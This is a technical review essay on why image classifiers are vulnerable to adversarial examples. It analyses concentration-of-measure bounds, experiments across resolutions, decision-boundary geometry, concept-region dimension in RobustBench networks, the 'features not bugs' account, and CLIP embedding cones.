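Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a bound for the cube in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that covers even classifiers that make no mistakes on clean images. It assumes that the network assigns less than half of the cube to class i, and that the images of that class have a probability density of at most U. A density of 1 everywhere would mean that they were spread evenly over the whole cube. A random image of class i is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with a probability of at least

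1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The proof starts from the set of images that the network does not assign to class i, which fills at least half of the cube. By a slightly sharper form of the concentration bound, the images farther than ε from this set have a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Since the density never exceeds U, the fraction of the class that is safe is at most U times that volume.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the safe share is at most 0.0432/6.283, or 0.7 per cent. At least 99.3 per cent of the images are therefore misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1, whereas the distance between two random images is 22.6. Any classifier would be vulnerable, regardless of its design or training.

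But if U were 1 for every class, images of cats and dogs would both be static, and nobody could tell them apart. If ten classes each occupied their own tenth of the cube, U would be 10 and the bound at ε = 1 would drop to 93 per cent. Once U exceeds 145, that bound falls below zero and is uninformative. Any class that fits into less than 1/145 of the cube has a U above 145, and photographs fit into a vastly smaller part. The most generous estimate given earlier for the human region was 10⁻⁶⁹² of the cube's volume. Images spread evenly over such a set have a U of 10⁶⁹², which makes the bound uninformative for any distance below 22.5.

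The bound is also of little use when the limit applies to each pixel value separately. Shafahi and colleagues found that, under such limits, the bound for the cube becomes uninformative as the number of dimensions grows.

### When a robust classifier can exist

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal ask instead what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They place the data in a ball of radius 1 and let the attacker move each point by up to ε. They prove that a classifier can withstand this attack on all but a share δ of the data only if at least one class has all but a share δ of its members in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

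A short argument shows why. Let S be the points of the class that no attack can move out of its region. If we enlarge S by ε on all sides, it must still fit inside the ball. Enlarging a set adds the least volume when the set is itself a ball, so S can have no more volume than a ball of radius 1 − ε. Its share of the space is therefore at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn).

For ε = 0.01 and n = 3,072, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

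A robust classifier requires classes with small volume, but small volume is not sufficient, since two tiny classes could lie right next to each other. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Most of each class must lie in a small set that does not overlap the other classes' sets, even when those sets are enlarged. A robust classifier exists for data that meet this condition. People easily classify slightly altered photographs, which suggests that cats and dogs are separate enough, but checking the condition for real images is generally intractable.

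The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) distinguishes papers that prove limits of this kind from papers that estimate how concentrated real datasets are. The estimates had mostly used small images such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so they could not show what happens as resolution rises.

### The same pictures at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by shrinking large pictures to several sizes, which changes the number of dimensions but not the subject. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 dishes, and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task was to name the generator. They also corrected a misprint in the published statement of Shafahi's bound, and the formula above is the corrected version.

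To estimate how much space a class takes up, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n,

so that the volume is exp(−λn). If the volume shrank at a steady exponential rate, λ would stay the same at every resolution. Instead it rose in every class. For the seeds, the average went from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, which corresponds to volumes of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ and 10⁻³⁴⁹⁴¹.

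The exact values are uncertain because a box in 27,648 dimensions has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions. The researchers had only a few hundred original pictures of most classes, so they made at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them. Even 30,000 independent images would barely be enough at the largest size, and having so few would by itself raise λ there by about 0.4. That explains only part of the increase, but the effect could be larger because the images include altered copies of the same pictures.

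For these volumes, Shafahi's bound is uninformative at realistic attack sizes. With λ = 0.80, it is informative only when the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about 0.80/π, or 0.25. Two images of pure static differ by only 0.17 on this measure, and successful attacks typically need a change of between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

The theory no longer gave any prediction, so Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 trained networks. These covered every combination of four designs, four treatments (ordinary training, adversarial training, and two methods that clean up the image first), four resolutions and the three sets of images. Each network was given images at only one resolution. For every image a network classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify it. They recorded the mean squared change that was enough for 90 per cent of the images.

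The table gives the results for the most robust network at each size. The last column is the mean squared change multiplied by the number of pixel values.

| Pictures | Size | Mean squared change | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 64 by 64 | 0.000667 | 8.2 |
| Seeds | 400 by 400 | 0.0000432 | 20.7 |
| Dishes | 64 by 64 | 0.000315 | 3.9 |
| Dishes | 400 by 400 | 0.0000566 | 27.2 |
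| Image generators | 64 by 64 | 0.0000711 | 0.9 |
| Image generators | 400 by 400 | 0.00000328 | 1.6 |

The attacker had to change each pixel value less in larger pictures. The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for the dishes and more than 20 for the image generators, where the networks may be relying on weaker cues, but the total distance rose in all three cases. The mean is the fairer measure of what a person would see, because enlarging a picture together with its perturbation leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the total squared distance by 39. Concentration of measure predicts a fixed total distance, which would have made the mean fall 39-fold. The mean did fall for these networks, but by less than the theory predicts.

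Classes thus took up a shrinking share of the space, which should leave more room for a robust classifier, yet attacks became easier. Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) offers some support for network design. It uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that various convolutional networks have adversarial examples even when their weights are random. These networks were not trained on any images, so the structure of real images cannot be the cause there, though trained networks may have further weaknesses.

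### Reaching a chosen class

If the region of every class lies close to every image, as Salvatore and colleagues argue, an attacker should be able to move an image of a dog into any class they choose with a small change. Shafahi's bound doesn't cover this, because it applies to attacks in which the image can end up anywhere outside its original class.

Goradel and colleagues extended it. Suppose that every class region has a volume share of at least V₀. The attacker can then reach any chosen class with a probability of at least 1 − U exp(−πε²), provided the allowed distance grows from ε to ε + ε₀, where

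ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π).

The extra distance is 0.86 for a class that fills a tenth of the cube and 1.48 for one that fills a thousandth, regardless of the number of dimensions. If the mean squared change stays fixed while images get larger, ε grows with √n, so the extra distance needed to reach a chosen class becomes negligible in comparison.

An accurate classifier with a fixed number of classes might not satisfy the assumption about V₀, although the researchers consider it reasonable for such a classifier. Photographs occupy almost none of the cube, so a network can classify them correctly while dividing the rest very unevenly among its classes. The digit network that Liu, Li and colleagues sampled seemed to assign less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ of the space to one of its two classes. The extended bound also contains U, so for realistic image classes it is as uninformative as the original.

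The experiments are stronger evidence for the claim than the theorem is. Averaged over the target classes, forcing a particular wrong answer required 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change needed to cause any wrong answer, or roughly 1.5 to 2 times the distance. For the hardest target class, the factor was between 3 and 6.5. For seeds and dishes, the average factor was lower at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64, as expected from the theorem. For the image generators it rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9, which the researchers attributed to numerical error in extremely small perturbations. They found no pair of classes for which the attack was practically impossible.

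### The distance to an ellipsoid

The preprint's own derivation starts from dimension instead of volume. It models the concept region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space and calculates the distance from a random image x to that ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's centre c is also a random point of the cube. Each coordinate of x and of c has a variance of 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference x − c has a variance of 1/6.

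The squared distance then splits into two parts:

1. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing can close the gap. Each direction contributes 1/6 on average, so together they contribute (D − d)/6.
2. In the other d directions, x typically lies √(d/6) from the centre. If the ellipsoid were a ball of radius R, it would cover the first R of that distance and leave √(d/6) − R, or nothing if R is larger.

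Salvatore and colleagues take R to be the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, which gives

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

With radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, R is √372, or about 19.3. The values in the last column of the table come from solving for the nearest point of the ellipsoid itself instead of using the ball.

| Dimension d | (D − d)/6 | Radial term | Formula | Exact nearest point |
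|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 508.7 | 0 | 508.7 | 508.7 |
| 3,060 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 12.9 | about 53 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 | about 52 |

The preprint's text reports about 50 at full dimension, over four times what its formula gives. The exact calculation also gives about 50, so the reported figure probably comes from the researchers' simulation. The formula's value is too low because it assumes a ball, which is equally wide in every direction. The ellipsoid is narrow in some directions, and a random point lies outside it mostly along those.

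When a region has all 3,072 dimensions, the first term is zero and the remaining distance depends only on the region's width. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, yet its squared distance from a random image is about (22.6 − 1)², or 468, which is almost as far as the flat 20-dimensional ellipsoid. The formula therefore shows that a flat region with few dimensions must be far from most images, but not that a region with many dimensions must be close.

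Even the wide ellipsoid is too far away to explain the usual attacks, which can cover a squared distance of at most 3.0. The formula gives 12.9 for a region of 3,060 dimensions, and the exact figure is about 53. R would have to be about 21.6 instead of 19.3 for the formula to give 3.0. The searches on standard networks covered squared distances close to zero, so the real regions lie much closer than the model predicts.

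Concentration of measure helps to explain the difference. The ellipsoid's volume is far greater than the cube's, but most of it lies outside the cube. If the part inside took up even 10⁻⁷⁰ of the cube's volume, at least half of all images would lie within a squared distance of about 50 of it. The model's ellipsoid is no closer than that, so it can contain hardly more than 10⁻⁷⁰ of the valid images. A real region of any shape with a moderate volume share would be far closer to most images than this ellipsoid is.

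### Boundaries around test images

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured distances from real photographs in trained networks, which none of these models does. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that their networks classified correctly, and searched for the shortest change to each image that produced any wrong answer. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then to both, and so on until they had 50 directions for each image.

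They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The table shows the percentage of images for which the first and the tenth direction reached a wrong answer within a given distance. The percentages come from dividing the reported accuracies by each network's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
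|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

For the standard network, every image had at least ten mutually perpendicular directions that led to an error within a distance of 0.5, or a squared distance of 0.25. A single flat boundary could not produce this result, because the first direction would point straight at the boundary and the others would run parallel to it and never cross it. The boundary must therefore bend around the image, or several boundaries must lie close to the image on different sides.

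Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions between the ones they had found. As they included more of the 50 directions, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more and more slowly. They conclude that errors near photographs form large, continuous areas, which contradicts the early view that errors lie in isolated pockets. However, they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, which could exclude up to 60 per cent of the random directions in the standard network. The boundary may be much farther away in those directions.

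The 50 directions are also the most vulnerable ones the search could find among 3,072, and the search counted any wrong answer, at any level of confidence. They therefore do not show that every class is equally near. The researchers used entropy to measure how varied the wrong classes were around the images of each class. It would be at least 2.2 if all nine wrong classes were equally common, but for the standard network it was between 1.01 and 1.79. Adversarial training moved the wrong classes farther away but raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes.

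On handwritten digits, the boundary was close in far fewer directions. A change of length 2 in the first direction made a standard network misclassify 98 per cent of the images, but a change of the same length in the tenth direction did so for only about 5 per cent. For more than 95 per cent of the digit images, the search found fewer than 30 directions that led to any error.

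## Whether smaller regions go with greater robustness

If a network is vulnerable because its regions are so large that they lie close to every image, a network with smaller regions should be harder to attack. Salvatore and colleagues therefore predicted that networks with higher robust accuracy would have lower-dimensional regions, and that lower-dimensional regions would lie farther from a random image. Both predictions held for the 18 CIFAR-10 networks they examined. In 2022, however, two of the same researchers had reported that the networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust.

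### The test on 18 networks

All 18 networks come from RobustBench, the public leaderboard. The standard WideResNet has a robust accuracy of 0, and the other 17 score between 41.4 and 73.7 per cent, so no network falls between 0 and 41 per cent. The participation ratio (PR), averaged over the classes, falls from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The two-nearest-neighbour dimension (2NN) falls from at least 500 to about 150. Over the same range, the squared distance from static to a region rises from almost 0 to about 600.

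The table shows five of the networks, with accuracies from RobustBench and the PR values that the preprint gives in figures.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training data | PR of its regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 94.8% | 0% | none | about 3,060 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.3% | 43.2% | none | 1,397 to 3,016 |
| WideResNet-28-10, defended | 88.3% | 60.0% | yes | 289 at the lowest |
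| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 50 million synthetic images | 80 at the lowest |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 300 million synthetic images | – |

Most of the fall in dimension occurs among the defended networks, so the correlation does not depend on the standard network alone. But the network with 43.2 per cent robust accuracy has a "frog" region with a PR of 3,016, hardly lower than the standard network's. A network can evidently become much more robust while at least one of its regions keeps nearly all of its measured dimension.

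The sample size probably doesn't affect the ranking, because the networks kept the same order at every sample size under both PR and 2NN.

The searches failed for class 5 of a network with a robust accuracy of 67.7 per cent and for class 7 of the WideResNet-94-16. In the usual numbering of CIFAR-10, these classes are dogs and horses, which had some of the lowest-dimensional regions in other robust networks. Leaving them out therefore probably raised the averages for those two networks, which would make the correlation look slightly weaker than it is. The researchers also left out all networks with masked gradients, so the result covers only networks that a gradient search can explore.

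Salvatore and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with 13 networks and nine of the 1,000 classes, using a threshold of 0.8 and only the PR. They included only networks with at least 70 per cent accuracy on ordinary images, to avoid mistaking differences in general quality for effects of robustness. Several of the networks are transformers, which differ greatly in design from the convolutional networks in the CIFAR-10 test. The PR again fell as robust accuracy rose, and the distance from static rose as the PR fell. The pattern therefore extends beyond tiny images and a single family of networks.

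### The best robust accuracy so far

The WideResNet-94-16 also held first place on RobustBench in April 2026, with 73.71 per cent. A variant that suppresses small variations in the network's internal activations scores 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack but only 73.10 under a stronger attack designed for the variant. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's 98 entries for this kind of attack on CIFAR-10 all date from 2018 to 2024, so the record has stood for about two years. The best RobustBench figure on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equally small pictures, is 42.7 per cent.

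Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. According to Bunzel, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65 per cent on these images, 5.85 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier.

### What the distances measure

The reported distances are upper limits on the shortest distance to a region, which is almost certainly much smaller for the most robust networks. Two unrelated static images have a squared distance of 512 on average, so a search that ends at a squared distance of 600 is farther from its starting image than another random image would typically be. The final image probably has strong contrast and retains almost nothing of the original static.

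The squared distance between an image of static and a photograph is only about 440. If a network gave even one photograph of a truck a confidence above 0.9, the "truck" region would typically lie within that squared distance of static. Robust networks give most photographs a confidence below 0.9, but a few probably exceed it.

The search would give a better estimate of the distance if, after reaching the region, it followed a straight line back toward the starting image until the confidence dropped to the threshold. This would remove detours, which matter most for the robust networks because some of them needed searches with momentum or added noise. Without this step, part of the rise in distance could come from the change in search method.

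The two predictions are also less independent than they seem, because longer searches remove more of the static they started from and so tend to return a lower PR.

Nor does a PR of 250 mean that a region has lost more than 2,800 of its dimensions. Suppose that 81 per cent of the variance in a collection of images is still evenly spread static, and the remaining 19 per cent lies in ten directions. Its PR is

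1 ÷ [10 × (0.19/10 + 0.81/3,072)² + 3,062 × (0.81/3,072)²] ≈ 255,

although the images still vary in all 3,072 directions. The low 2NN suggests that the real images have lost more variation than this. A million images of the mixture would have a 2NN of very roughly 300, compared with about 150 for the most robust networks.

The distances also do little to explain the attacks that still succeed. The WideResNet-94-16 classifies 93.7 per cent of unaltered test images correctly and 73.7 per cent under attack, so an attacker can make it misclassify about 20 more images in every 100. Each of those attacks moves an image a squared distance of at most 3.0, while the searches covered around 600 in networks of this kind, which is about 14 times as far in plain distance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a chosen wrong answer took only about 1.5 to 2 times the distance needed for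 any wrong answer, so the choice of target explains little of the gap. The searches also had to reach a confidence of 0.9, while an attack succeeds as soon as a wrong class scores highest. The average distance over many starting points can also be large even if a minority of photographs lie very close to a boundary.

A made-up task shows that a network's class boundary can lie close to static without lying close to photographs. Suppose one class consists of dark photographs with an average pixel value of 0.25, the other consists of bright ones with an average of 0.75, and a network classifies them by average brightness alone. Static has an average very close to 0.5, so it lies within about 0.3 of the boundary. If the network's confidence rises steeply there, searches that start from static will hardly move, and they will yield the PR of pure static, about 3,063, for both classes. By these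 measurements, the network looks like the most vulnerable one in the sample. But an attacker would have to brighten every pixel of a dark photograph by 64 levels to change its label, well above the usual limit of eight. The network therefore has perfect robust accuracy, and both its regions are full-dimensional even if the photographs vary in only 20 directions.

Real classifiers do not seem to behave like this one. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the searches for the "truck" region, starting from photographs of other classes. Networks whose "truck" region was far from static also had one far from these photographs. Still, the example shows that robustness does not in general require a lower dimension. If recognising cats and trucks does require one, the reason must lie in those tasks or in how networks learn them.

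### The confidence threshold

The threshold of 0.9 is stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. Standard networks often assign correctly classified photographs a confidence of 95 per cent or more, whereas robust networks assign them only 60 to 70 per cent. In a robust network, the search therefore has to find images that receive higher confidence than typical photographs do.

The size of this handicap follows from the formula that turns class scores into probabilities. With nine equally scored rivals, a class reaches a probability p when its score leads theirs by

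ln[9p ÷ (1 − p)].

A probability of 0.65 requires a lead of 2.82, and 0.9 requires a lead of 4.39. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1.56 would therefore raise a probability of 0.65 to 0.9. Each image's highest-scoring class would stay the same, so the network would give the same answers and be exactly as robust. But its regions at the 0.9 threshold would grow to include everything previously given a probability above 0.65.

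The size of a region at a fixed threshold therefore depends partly on how high the network's confidence scores are, which engineers can change independently of its robust accuracy. Adversarial training tends to produce networks with lower confidence scores, so using a fixed threshold could by itself produce some correlation between robustness and small regions.

The preprint gives no results for the same network at several thresholds, so we don't know how much of the reported correlation comes from the threshold. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at its median confidence on photographs it classifies correctly. The threshold probably does not explain the whole correlation. Searches in a standard network move so little that a slightly stricter threshold would hardly lengthen them, whereas searches in the most robust networks end far from where they began.

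### Adversarial training as a common cause

Bunzel describes all the defended networks on RobustBench as adversarially trained. Adversarial training therefore gives the 17 defended networks in the sample their robustness, and it could also shrink their regions. Smaller regions would then go with greater robustness even if the size of the regions had no influence on robustness.

There is a plausible mechanism for this. Adversarial training teaches a network to respond less to small changes. Suppose that the logarithm of the "cat" probability changes by at most L for each unit of distance. To raise this probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a search must then travel at least

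(ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) ÷ L ≈ 2.2 ÷ L.

Halving L doubles this minimum distance and quadruples its square. A network with a gentler slope is harder to attack, and its regions lie farther from static. Searches that start from static are therefore longer and lose more of their original variation, which lowers the PR. A gentler slope could explain all the reported correlations, and the change in dimension would then be a by-product. The measurements from photographs suggest that the slope near photographs, where training acts on it, is related to the slope near static, though the two need not match.

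Other differences between the networks are less likely to be the cause. The more robust networks tend to be larger and have more training data, often millions of synthetic images. But Fort and colleagues found in 2022 that wider networks and larger training sets produced regions of higher dimension. If that also holds for adversarially trained networks, size and data should have worked against the trend that the 2026 preprint reports. Salvatore and colleagues think the synthetic images bring a network's regions closer to the true distribution of the data. That would fit their account, but they did not test it separately.

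An experiment could separate the two explanations by lowering the dimension of the regions directly and then measuring robust accuracy, but nobody seems to have published one. According to the preprint, none of the 18 networks was trained to change the dimension of its regions. RobustBench lists two defences with related aims, *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) and *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), with robust accuracies of 1.35 and 0.28 per cent. Their failure is only weak evidence against the idea, because neither title refers to the dimension of a region of input space.

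It would also help to study networks made robust without adversarial training. Randomized smoothing averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image, and diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean up the image before classification. If the regions of these networks were also small, adversarial training could not be the only link between size and robustness. Such systems may be harder to search because some provide no simple gradient to follow.

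### The opposite result from 2022

Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli are authors of both the 2022 paper and the 2026 preprint. The earlier paper concluded that "higher performing and more robust models have higher dimensional" regions. The March 2026 version of the preprint does not cite it. The studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Fort and colleagues | Salvatore and colleagues |
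|---|---|---|
| Kind of robustness | random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption | strong attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel value |
| Networks | WideResNets of 11 widths, trained from 15 random starts each | one standard and 17 adversarially trained networks |
| Confidence threshold | mostly 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Starting points | photographs | static |
| Measure of dimension | cutting-plane dimension | PR and 2NN |
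| Dimension of the more robust networks | higher | lower |

The most important difference is probably the kind of robustness measured. Fort and colleagues tested robustness to noise by adding a random amount to each pixel value, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and recording how far accuracy fell. Random changes seldom push an input across even a nearby boundary, but an attacker chooses changes that move it directly toward the boundary. A network can therefore resist noise almost perfectly and still have a robust accuracy of zero.

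The 2022 networks had ordinary training with AutoAugment, which changes the colours and shapes in the training pictures, and no reported defence against attacks, so they would probably all have scored close to 0 in the 2026 test. In that case both correlations can hold, because the 2022 one describes differences among standard networks and the 2026 one describes what happens when adversarial training makes networks robust to attacks. However, Fort and colleagues expected a connection, and cited earlier work in which robustness to noise was a useful predictor of robustness to attacks.

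Different networks also lead in the two kinds of robustness. On RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble of heavily pruned networks shares first place with 92.78 per cent accuracy. Pruning, which removes most of a network's connections during or after training, is not a defence against attacks.

The measures may disagree as well. The standard networks of 2022 had regions of 3,000 dimensions or more, so well-trained ones can differ by only a few dozen of the 3,072 dimensions. The PR could hardly detect such differences, because in standard networks it mostly reflects the static starting points. Unlike the PR, the cutting-plane dimension also depends on how wide the region looks from a photograph. The cutting-plane dimension might still fall in adversarially trained networks, since a region looks smaller from farther away, but the 2022 paper reports no slices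 through such networks. Running the slices on the 18 networks of 2026 would be the most direct way to find out whether the two results really conflict.

Network width may explain the 2022 correlation between dimension and robustness, even if the two are not directly linked. Wider networks were more accurate and had regions of higher dimension. If they also classified corrupted images better, as more accurate networks often do, dimension and robustness would rise together. For the noise test, the researchers measured the dimension of only two classes because the measurement takes a lot of computation.

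The difference in threshold could matter too. At 0.5, the region of a robust network that rarely assigns high confidence includes most of the photographs it classifies correctly, but at 0.9 it excludes most of them. Some of the small regions in the 2026 preprint might be considerably larger at the threshold used in 2022.

Even the dimension of photographs differs between the papers. Salvatore and colleagues give a PR of about 10 for a CIFAR-10 class, while Fort and colleagues gave 260 ± 30. This matters because the most robust networks have an average PR of about 250, so by the 2022 figure their regions would already match photographs. But that figure conflicts with another in the same paper, which says that about 98 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance. The PR is largest when those directions share the 90 per cent equally, and even then it cannot exceed

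1 ÷ (0.9² ÷ 98) ≈ 121.

The value of 260 is therefore probably an error, or the researchers calculated it in some other way.

Ensembles were the exception in 2022, when Fort and colleagues trained several networks separately and averaged their probabilities. Larger ensembles were more accurate and had lower-dimensional regions. An image generally needs high confidence from several members to reach a high average, so the ensemble's region is roughly the overlap of theirs. If two flat regions have *a* and *b* fewer dimensions than the full space, their overlap has *a* + *b* fewer. Consistent with this, the number of missing dimensions in small ensembles grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks.

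This makes ensembles an easy way to test the 2026 hypothesis. One could average two, five and ten standard networks, measure each ensemble's regions, and attack it with AutoAttack. Any gain in robust accuracy would be hard to attribute to adversarial training, since none of the networks would have had it. The test might not distinguish the explanations if the dimension fell too little, or if averaging also made the slopes gentler.

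Low dimension alone does not make a network good at its task. The 2022 networks trained on shuffled labels had regions of lower dimension, yet they could not classify new photographs. The claim in the 2026 preprint is only that robustness requires low dimension, and these networks do not contradict it.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gives the best-known rival explanation. It argues that photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the right class. A network trained only for accuracy tends to use these patterns, so an attacker can replace the faint pattern for "dog" with the one for "cat" without visibly changing the picture.

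To make this precise, take two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature be any number f(x) that one can compute from an image x. The feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0,

so that its sign tends to match the class. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed each image, within the limit, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. The argument concerns features that are useful but not robust.

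The main evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave every photograph a wrong label by a fixed rule, for example labelling all dogs "cat". They then perturbed each photograph slightly until a standard network agreed with the wrong label, and trained a new network on the perturbed photographs and their wrong labels. The new network learned to classify unaltered test photographs correctly. It could not have learned this from the visible shapes, because every dog in its training set was labelled "cat". It must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore contained patterns that help to recognise real cats.

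In another version of the experiment, the researchers chose the wrong labels at random instead of by the fixed rule. Gabriel Goh showed that the perturbations could then carry faint traces of ordinary, visible features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that such leakage can occur but point out that it cannot explain their main result, which used the fixed rule. Under that rule, visible features point to the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do badly on the test.

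They also altered the CIFAR-10 training set so that ordinary training, without any attacks, produced networks with some robustness. The same designs and training methods produce vulnerable networks from the original photographs, so the data must be part of the cause.

Salvatore and colleagues make two objections to this account. The first is that accepting a network's use of invisible features means giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. This objection concerns what researchers should aim for, not why the attacks work. The second is that invisible features alone would not explain why the whole region has a much lower dimension in robust networks, since a network could ignore those features and leave the rest of its region unchanged.

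The second objection is weaker than it seems, because dropping the faint features could itself change the dimension. Suppose a standard network recognises a faint "cat" pattern that changes each pixel value by 0.01. Adding this pattern to static moves the image a squared distance of 3,072 × 0.01², or about 0.3, and leaves nearly all of the static in place. Suppose a robust network ignores the pattern and responds only to visible shapes that change each value by 0.2. The squared distance rises to about 123, and the shapes add a large amount of variation in a few directions. The PR then falls sharply, even though the robust network differs only in ignoring the faint features.

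The two accounts can also both be right. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, and accept that high dimension and concentration of measure can also cause vulnerability. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not carry over to others. New networks trained on these examples did not learn to recognise real photographs, so some perturbations exploit the quirks of one network and contain no useful features. In the terms of the 2026 preprint, useful features could explain why a network's regions extend towards photographs in particular directions, and geometry could explain how far they extend in other directions.

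But size alone does not explain the experiment with the wrong labels. If the "cat" region were close to a dog photograph only because it fills so much of the space, the shortest path into it could run in any direction, and there would be no reason to expect a new network trained on such perturbed photographs to learn anything about real cats. It would also be a coincidence that perturbations made for one network so often fool another.

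The accounts differ about what would happen if a network were trained to assign equal probabilities to all classes on static, without adversarial training. If it stayed uncertain even when someone deliberately searched for static it would classify confidently, the regions would lose most of their volume, but the network would still use faint patterns in photographs. On the features account, attacks on photographs should still succeed. If the overall size of the regions makes a network vulnerable, its robust accuracy should rise noticeably.

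If invisible features are an important cause, one might expect networks that process images more like people do to be more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for this pattern in 144 ImageNet networks, using 105 tests of how well a network matches recordings from primate brains, human behaviour or standards of visual performance. They attacked the networks with changes of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 brightness level, far below the usual limit, because larger changes would have left too few differences between the networks to compare. The average score for human-like behaviour explained about 6 per cent of the variation in robust accuracy at the smallest setting and practically none at the largest.

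Some individual tests predicted robustness much better than the averages did. Hoak and colleagues found that the robust networks processed texture more as people do, and that networks that could recognise objects without their overall shape tended to be less robust. A few of the 105 tests would correlate with robustness by chance, but the researchers saw a consistent pattern among the strongest ones. General resemblance to human vision therefore predicts little about robustness, and a network may need to match people in a few particular respects. The dimension of its concept regions could be one of these respects, and measuring it for the same 144 networks would show whether it predicts robustness better than the tests of texture and shape.

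## Concept regions inside models and in language

The regions measured so far are all sets of images. But many researchers look for concepts in a network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between receiving an image and producing its final answer. A concept then corresponds to a region of activation space, which has one axis for each activation. Such a region can be tiny even if the set of inputs that lead into it is vast.

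### From activations back to inputs

Let f(x) be the activations that an input x produces at a chosen stage, and let C be a region of activation space. The inputs that lead into C are

f⁻¹(C) = { x in the input space : f(x) is in C }.

The size of C does not determine the size of this set. For example, if a network maps every input to the same point in activation space, then all inputs land in a tiny region around that point, and none land in a region that fills the rest of the space.

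CLIP shows how different the two sizes can be in a real model. The version that Salvatore and colleagues studied at full image size turns each image and description into a vector of 512 numbers. The similarity score depends only on the angle between two vectors, so at the threshold of 0.6, the region for a description is a cone around its vector, with 53 degrees between the cone's axis and its edge.

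To estimate what share of all directions lies in the cone, take the part of it within a distance of 1 from the tip. This part fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. In n dimensions, the cone's share of a ball of radius 1 is therefore at most 0.8ⁿ, and its share of all directions is the same. For 512 dimensions the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰. A sharper estimate for a threshold c, accurate when n is large, is

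share ≈ (1 − c²)^((n−1)/2) ÷ (c × √(2πn)).

This gives about 9 × 10⁻⁵², or roughly 1 in 10⁵¹.

| Dimensions | Share of directions with a cosine of at least 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 512 | 9 × 10⁻⁵² |

The share shrinks because the squares of a direction's cosines with n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. In 512 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.04, whereas a cosine of 0.6 means that a single axis accounts for 36 per cent of the total.

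Yet the images that the searches found in these cones had a participation ratio of more than 135,000, out of 150,528 pixel dimensions. The count used earlier for metamers explains how images in such narrow cones can vary in so many dimensions. A direction in 512 dimensions has 511 degrees of freedom, so the images that share one exact direction typically form a set of at least 150,528 − 511 = 150,017 dimensions. A cone also includes nearby directions, which allows some movement in the other 511 dimensions. If any image maps to the inside of a cone, the set of images that map there is therefore full-dimensional, however narrow the cone is.

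CLIP does not spread images evenly over all directions, so the share of images that land in the cone could be much larger or much smaller than the cone's share of directions, 1 in 10⁵¹. A random direction would reach static's usual score of 0.25 only about five times in a billion, so even static occupies a narrow part of the embedding space. Measuring the share that lands in the cone would require sampling images.

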